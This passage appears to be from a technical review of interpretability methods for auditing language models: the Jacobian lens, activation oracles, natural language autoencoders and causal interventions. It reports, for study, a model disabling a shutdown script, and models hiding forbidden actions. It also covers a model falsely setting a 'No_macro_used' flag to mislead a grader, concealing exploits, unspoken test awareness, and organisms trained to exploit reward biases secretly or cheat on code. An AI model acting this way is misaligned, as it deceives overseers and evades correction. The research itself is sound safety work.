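A map of the weights between all features would be more useful than a graph for each prompt, because it might allow predictions about untried prompts. Turner and colleagues explain that such a map is hard to read because features affect one another through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. As a result, two features that never interact in practice can still have a large weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found many such weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. A graph for one prompt avoids most of this clutter because it includes only active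 features, but it explains only that prompt.

### From a prompt to an explanation

A standard attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it also leaves out why an attention head attended to one token rather than another. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a behaviour that turned out to depend on this omitted part of the computation.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. They then added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The model got only 62 of these right (48.1%). It gave the wrong letter on the others, without openly refusing to answer.

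The model may have worked out the right answer and then deliberately chosen the other one, or the harmful context may have stopped it from finding the right answer. Its accuracy does not show which happened, because it could score near 50% either by guessing or by reversing the answer on about half of the questions.

Goel and colleagues looked at the attention heads, using features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. If the stream at each token is roughly a sum of features, an attention score is a sum over pairs of features. With $f_a$ and $d_a$ for the strength and direction of a feature at the token doing the attending, and $g_b$ and $d_b$ for one at the token it attends to:

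$$s_{i,j} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; (d_a W_Q)\cdot(d_b W_K)$$

Each pair of features can raise or lower the attention score. Suppose the right answer normally scores 3 and the wrong one 1, which gives the right answer 88% of the attention shared between them. If one pair of features subtracts 3 from the right answer's score, its share falls to 27%. Goel and colleagues found an interaction of this kind between harm-detection features on the token receiving attention and refusal features on the token attending to it. Together they lowered the correct answer's score, so the heads failed to attend to it.

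Goel and colleagues traced the effect to a single refusal feature. Steering against that feature alone raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, or 120 of the 129 questions. This is good evidence that the feature causes most of the errors. It also favours the explanation that refusal interferes with finding the answer, though the model could still represent the right answer somewhere else. They ask readers to treat their results as preliminary.

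An evaluator who saw only the outputs could have discovered that a harmful context lowers accuracy. Examining the internals also revealed a cause and a way to recover most of the ability the model was failing to show.

### The Jacobian lens

Labelling all the features in a large autoencoder takes a lot of work. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), avoids this by using the model's own vocabulary as labels.

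Where the logit lens treats a middle layer as the last one, the Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers usually do. If someone slightly changes one number in the stream at layer $\ell$, the numbers at the final layer will shift too, both at the same token and at later ones. Anthropic's researchers calculated these shifts on a thousand prompts and averaged them into one matrix per layer. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the average change in the $b$-th final number per unit of change in the $a$-th number at layer $\ell$:

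$$(J_\ell)_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_{\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t',b}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t,a}}\right], \qquad z^{(\ell)} = x^{\ell} J_\ell W_U$$

This again leaves out a rescaling step. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens. The shifts on any single prompt depend partly on its subject. Averaging over many prompts leaves the words that an activation tends to make the model say across contexts, immediately or later. The output is a ranked list of words for each token at each layer.

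Calculating the matrices requires gradients, and therefore white-box access, but applying them requires only activations and the unembedding matrix. A developer could give an evaluator these without releasing the rest of the weights.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, a swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

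The "spider" direction might have changed the answer only because it already contained some of the direction for "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the direction for the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the one for the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model represents the spider before it works out the number of legs.

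They also built representations of concepts without the lens and split each into two parts, one that a few lens directions could express and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect in Sonnet 4.5 on two tasks. In one task, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated step.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five outputs | New answer ranked first |
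|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part that lens directions can express | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Lens directions could express only about 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the other task, but this part had most of the effect on what the model said and how it reasoned towards an answer.

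The lens captures far less than everything an activation represents. Usually no more than about 25 of its directions are meaningfully active at once, together accounting for at most 10% of an activation's variance. The model does much of its processing without them. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's researchers accept that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might likewise bypass the words the lens can detect.

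They also tested the lens on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, such as an arithmetic question. Neither word appeared for a normal model, and the logit lens showed neither for the flawed one. However, the researchers knew which words to count, while an auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out from a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

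Another model organism had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after the model was trained on documents describing cheating, before it went through reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. They may therefore partly reflect the subject of those documents, not only a tendency to cheat.

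Because the lens uses single tokens, it shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, as two separate words. It can also list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to a minority of token positions that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and learns which groups to discard. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

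### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are worth using only if the network's own neurons are too tangled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they mostly aren't. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition.

That evidence looked strong at the time. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons in a small language model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

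Cammarata now blames the tools and older network designs for neurons that are hard to interpret. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, contained almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. Superposition would have predicted neurons that combined unrelated concepts instead.

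Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

The dispute centers on what counts as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as orderly growth by "recursive generalization", but someone who looked only at the finished neuron could reasonably call it polysemantic. Under either description, an evaluator couldn't tell from the neuron's activity alone which of these the model had detected.

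The claim is consistent with the earlier point that single coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. Neurons are inside the feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so rotating those numbers would change the model's behaviour. If Cammarata is right, evaluators should ask for neuron activations as well as the residual stream, and could interpret those activations without training a second network.

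Goodfire published further evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token, raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. Goodfire also reports that automated descriptions of neurons predict when they will be active. But if a model computed a million neuron activations for a token, removing 92% would still leave 80,000 to read. A small average increase in loss could also hide large errors on rare inputs.

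testingthewaters raises a related objection, that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used. People want to understand internals mainly so that they can anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post therefore suggests testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, glitch tokens and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, which is whether a description tells you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

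Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with the company, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The high counts of readable neurons are a good reason to try neurons before training an autoencoder, but they do not show that someone who can read each neuron can predict what the whole network will do. Signals between neurons in different layers also pass through the residual stream, so the misleading weights Turner and colleagues describe could appear between neurons too.

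### Retreat from full reverse-engineering

For years, the most ambitious aim of this research was to read a network as a programmer reads code. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from that aim over the previous year. Nanda and colleagues explain that even near-complete reverse-engineering seemed a long way off, while partial understanding had already proved useful. They also thought that very powerful AI might arrive soon, which would leave less time for research that takes a long time to produce useful results.

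The team's other reason was that it had found it easy to fool itself. It had measured sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, and says that in the first six months it learned little about whether they could make activations interpretable. It now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a test that stands in for the real goal and has an objective result, and trying the simplest methods first.

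Explanations of a model's behaviour may not involve its internals at all. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. Researchers read its chain of thought and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what led to particular decisions. The team has also made more progress in translating activations into words than in fully explaining a model's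 mechanisms.

The two teams differ on method. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them during the research. His team tends to explore a puzzling behaviour with whatever tools are available until they understand it.

Defenders of the older aim object to letting practical tests decide what to study. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that researchers who require a plan for impact will miss discoveries of that size. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that methods for studying internals require more resources than black-box methods but have to compete with them on the same scores. It argues that this competition selects for work that scores well, even if that work explains little.

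Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs. They want some of the field to continue it, and say their own team disagrees about how much to do. But they argue that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that a scientific explanation should make testable predictions. Cammarata answers more directly that full understanding would be much closer if networks turned out to be readable as they are.

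Researchers at Anthropic are also still working towards the ambitious aim, but on a very small scale. According to Turner and colleagues, until August 2026 researchers had no trained transformer in which they could identify specific misleading weights and measure their effects. Turner's team trained a single-layer model to get one.

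## Translating activations into words

The Jacobian lens can show only single words, but researchers have also trained language models to take an activation as input and describe it in whole sentences. These descriptions are easy to read, but it is much harder to check whether they are true.

### Asking questions about an activation

Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 as LatentQA, in which a model receives activations and an ordinary-language question that it has to answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, which they called activation oracles, on a wider range of such questions.

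An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. Researchers run the target on some text and save its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt with the layer number, a placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, a program rescales each saved activation $v$ and adds it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

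$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), the program shrinks $v$ to the same length, (0, 5), and adds it to $h$ to get (3, 9). The oracle's remaining layers then run as usual and produce an answer in words. The rescaling lets the same oracle take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations.

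Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Source of the activations | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | A conversation in which the assistant had been told, for example, to act like a pirate | An answer to a question such as what tone the assistant takes |
| Yes-or-no classification | The end of a film review, a factual statement or another short text | Whether the review is positive, the statement true, and so on |
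| Context prediction | Between 1 and 20 consecutive tokens of ordinary text | Up to 20 tokens that came before or after them |

The correct answers used in training all come from text or labels that the researchers already had. The researchers could not include examples of a production model hiding a goal, because nobody knows which activations those would be. The reliability of an oracle's answers about hidden goals therefore depends on how well it generalises from training examples about pirates and film reviews. The training also gave the oracles no practice in expressing uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and usually give an answer even when they have little evidence.

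The skill generalises to some extent to altered models whose activations the oracle was not trained on. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. When a Llama model followed a hidden instruction that it had decoded from scrambled text, the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%.

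Still, an evaluator who didn't already know the secret word would struggle to tell which answers were correct when the oracle is right only 21% of the time. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a black-box method beat the oracle by having the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to give a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording questions raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The paper's main proposal is a method that doesn't require a question.

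### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes four or five short snippets of text about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, training reduces the average squared error:

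$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

This method works like a sparse autoencoder, but with English text in place of the list of feature strengths. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because the reconstruction is compared with the original activation.

Training can adjust the reconstructor's weights directly to bring its output closer to $h$, because that output consists of numbers. The verbalizer produces sampled words, so it is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

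The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, with instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. This keeps the text readable, but the descriptions start out as one model's guesses about another, which the researchers accept introduces unknown biases.

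They measure the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always guesses the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Training on the summaries typically gave a score of 0.3–0.4. Full training raised it to 0.6–0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

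The two models could have reached that score with a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the snippets and translated the text into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A better reconstruction does not always come with a more useful description, though. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for the open model Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Every test score rose steeply in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at showing how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such facts may matter to an auditor but contribute little to the reconstruction.

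### Editing the description

Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Opus normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, changing "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Opus's activation, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

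$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked in only about half the attempts, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one didn't change Opus's behaviour.

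Adding a direction related to mice might make "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random direction, even though the edit added nothing about odd numbers. However, changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour on Anthropic's public service.

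Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind Opus's choice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the activation affects the choice but not that it must be a belief. The activation could equally represent the task's instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and steering would work the same way. Evaluators need to resolve this question before reporting what the model believed, but not if they only want to know what changes its answer.

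### From strange answers to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and Opus replied in Russian, but the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to the language Opus would switch to well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

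Opus seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

This is the most convincing of Anthropic's case studies because the faulty training data are evidence independent of the descriptions. It also shows the advantage of a method that doesn't require a question, since probably no one would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model took an English speaker for a Russian. An outside evaluator who had the descriptions but not the training data could have suspected the same thing, but would have had to ask the developer to confirm it.

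In another case from the same audit, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone.

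Audits of later models produced more worrying descriptions. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions presented this as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose that did not appear in the model's output. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of the same model also removed evidence of an exploit it had devised, which the descriptions presented as an attempt to avoid detection. They add that Anthropic found further cases of apparent reasoning about a grader in the training of Claude Opus 4.8, and that this reasoning appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

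### Unspoken awareness of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested but did not write that it was. They took 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had another model check whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. This model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

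By this measure, Opus showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

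A single description is enough to count a transcript as aware, so false alarms add up, as they do for a probe that takes the maximum over tokens. One wrong mention in 1,000 descriptions would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. Two of 50 transcripts from real coding work were counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when expected. It rose when they steered Opus towards test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness than Opus's own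 written reasoning did, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to cover a long response. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions; a rate of 20%, for example, does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

Šekrst and Geld object that the checks cannot distinguish a suspicion of being tested from a simpler reaction to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, because both would change in the same way. Some of the descriptions support this objection. One that was counted as awareness on SWE-bench contained only a remark that the text fitted that benchmark's task format. The measure is therefore better evidence that Opus represented the signs of a test than that it concluded it was being tested.

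### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

The test closest to an outside evaluator's work used the flawed version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed biases in reward models and hides this. Its training documents described a fictional Oxford study of 52 such biases, and further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model was aware of these biases as a known phenomenon, rather than just list its strange habits.

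Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but didn't reveal the idea that connected them. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to display a habit, generated descriptions of the activations across the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases" in them.

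This is a real gain on a hard task, though the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It didn't help when agents could search only the model's pretraining documents, because a search for "reward model" led almost immediately to the fictional study. When agents could search all the training data, they mostly searched data from the later stages, and the autoencoder raised their success rate.

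The result also depended on which layer the researchers chose. The autoencoder in this test read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the depth used for the main Claude versions, mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor who had started at that layer would probably have missed the aim.

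### Plausible but false details

Descriptions often contain false details. According to one description, a passage about Korean historical records cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage never named. The false details are usually related to the subject, which makes them harder to notice. Their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

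To work around the problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust the general theme of a description more than its names or quotations, and they give a claim more weight if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. They also check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself and try to confirm anything important by another method.

In tests of the first two rules on Opus 4.6, claims about themes were more often true than claims about specifics, and true claims recurred more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

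Checking for repetition takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens before describing them. Averaging obscured a secret word that was mainly visible at one token. It helped with detecting made-up facts, because the signs of fabrication were spread over the whole false passage, but it stopped helping once the averaging extended beyond that passage.

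All the tests of accuracy so far concern claims about the text, because people can check those. An auditor cares more about claims about what the model is doing, and Šekrst and Geld explain why a good reconstruction does not support these. Suppose a description reads, "This state occurs with words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the reconstruction score. Yet according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), reconstruction is still the main criterion users of these autoencoders apply.

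Šekrst and Geld also argue that the advice to confirm findings by other methods fails where auditors need it most. Researchers know the hidden aim of a model they deliberately made flawed, but for a production model they have no known aims or beliefs to check findings against. However, many claims about a model's aims imply something about its behaviour, and an auditor can test those implications by changing the prompt or the activation.

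Two attempts to reduce false claims have had some success. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones. The verbalizer learned to be vague when they did this throughout training, but doing it only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy substantially and made the text only slightly vaguer. The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead scored each description by how well it predicted the whole range of activations that would fit it. This slowed the growth of false claims and bad writing in three families of open models.

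### Whether the text adds anything to the prompt

A true description of an activation may still be useless if it reveals nothing about the target model that a reader of the prompt would have missed. Activations contain much of the prompt, so the model that describes them could recover the prompt and then answer using information learned in its own training.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on methods that came before activation oracles, including a model trained on the LatentQA data. "Privileged" here means information that someone can get from a model's internals but not by prompting it. On factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model averaged 64% correct whether it received activations or only the text of the prompt. A Ministral model averaged 61% with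 activations and 68% with text.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from the activations, and had a language model answer from the rebuilt text. This method did about as well as the trained verbalizer on most of the questions. A high score on these questions therefore shows only that the prompt can be recovered from the activations.

For a stricter test, the researchers invented people with a nationality, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the target on these people's biographies. The prompt gave only a person's name, so the verbalizer would have to get the rest from the target's activations. When nationality could be guessed from the names, the verbalizer named the right country for 72% of people, compared with 36% for a model that saw only the text. After the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer helped, the figures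 fell to 3% and 2%. With invented countries and foods, neither got any answers right.

They also reversed the setup, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer would have had no facts to report. This one gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average across the six attributes, compared with 24% when the target had also learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the right answers were luck, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

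Later methods do better on this test. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with shuffled attributes. Their oracles scored about 14% for open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret words in the Gemma models weren't in the prompt either. So oracles can extract some information that exists only in the target's weights, though not reliably. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes recovery of the surrounding text as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles.

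Bazzani and Mossing made a similar comparison for natural language autoencoders. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Its activations evidently contained information that it did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the descriptions or the text.

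An evaluator of a small model might therefore learn more by giving the transcript to a stronger model than by reading activations. This is less useful for the most capable models, because there may be no stronger model to read the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a different task, forecasting, and found that activation tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

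### Why a model is best at describing itself

Models tend to explain their own activations better than other models can, and some researchers have taken this as evidence of privileged access. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that this advantage comes from the architecture. A model's layers already work with activations in its own format, while another model would first have to learn to convert them. The advantage therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate ability to inspect itself.

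Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their trained verbalizer answered more than 60% of the factual questions when it was a copy of the target model. When they trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations instead, it answered about 8% on average. Ministral could answer the questions from the text, so the difficulty must have been in reading the activations.

Singh and colleagues also tested claims that models can report on their own states without special training. In one earlier study, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict these labels equally well from the input embeddings, which contain no information about later processing. In another test, Llama-3.1-70B could often detect when researchers had added a concept to its activations, but it also tended to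 report tampering when merely prompted to be obsessed with a concept. It may have detected that something was unusual without being able to tell where the change came from.

The descriptions can still be useful, because a verbalizer doesn't need to introspect to produce accurate text. But evaluators have no reason to treat them as self-reports, even when they are in the first person, and have to check them as they would the readings of any other instrument.

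If a good verbalizer has to start as a copy of its target model, an evaluator who receives saved activations but not that model's weights cannot build one. The developer would have to train the verbalizer and either share it or run it for the evaluator. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the main stage of training took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

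## Changing internals to test what causes a behaviour

The truth probe in Minerva-7B found information that the model did not seem to use. Researchers test what information a model uses by changing its internals during a run and checking whether the output changes.

### Removing, swapping and steering

The simplest change is to remove a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros. Researchers call this ablation. Later layers may never have received zeros from that head during training, so researchers often substitute the head's average output over many prompts. With $c$ for the component's output and $\bar c$ for its average:

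$$c \rightarrow 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad c \rightarrow \bar c$$

They can also remove a single direction from the residual stream and leave the rest alone. If $\hat d$ is a direction of length 1:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

For example, if $x$ is (3, 4) and $\hat d$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had in another run. Suppose researchers give a model the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and measure $m$, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". In this invented example, $m$ is 5 for the French prompt and −5 for the Italian one. The researchers save the output of head A at the token "is" during the French run. They then run the Italian prompt, put the saved output in place of head A's own, and let the later layers continue as usual. If $m$ rises to 2, the patch has produced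 70% of the difference between the two runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Italy}}}{m_{\text{France}} - m_{\text{Italy}}} = \frac{2-(-5)}{5-(-5)} = 0.7$$

Suppose a probe can also read the country perfectly from the output of head B, but patching head B leaves $m$ at −5, so the effect is 0. Head B's output contains the country, but the model doesn't seem to use it there to choose between Paris and Rome. Because the prompts differ by only one word, the patch changes little apart from the country.

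Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The direction can be a difference between two averages, as in the simplest probes, or it can come from a sparse autoencoder or an edited description. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the property by subtracting the same amount however strongly the property is present. With $x$ at (3, 4), $d$ at (1, 0) and $\alpha$ at −5, the result is (−2, 4), whereas removing the direction would give (0, 4). Subtracting a direction for "this is a test" too strongly may therefore put the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

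### What counts as evidence of a cause

Evidence that a component causes a behaviour is strongest when removing the component makes the behaviour rarer and patching its activations into another run makes the behaviour appear. The effect should hold on prompts the researchers did not use to find the component. An equally large change elsewhere in the model should affect the behaviour less, and the intervention should leave the model's other abilities intact.

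The last two conditions guard against side effects. A large enough disturbance anywhere in a model can stop it from refusing a request or doing arithmetic, but this doesn't show that the disturbed component was responsible for either behaviour. Even a moderate change can affect other behaviours. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measures how steering for traits with no explicit connection to refusal, such as openness, changes the success rate of attacks on the model.

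Backup pathways can make an important component look irrelevant. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", and head C adds nothing while head A is working but adds 2.5 when head A's output is missing. Removing head A alone lowers the logit by only 0.5, but removing both heads lowers it by 3. An evaluator who removed one head at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so seeing no effect when a component is removed is weak evidence that it plays no part.

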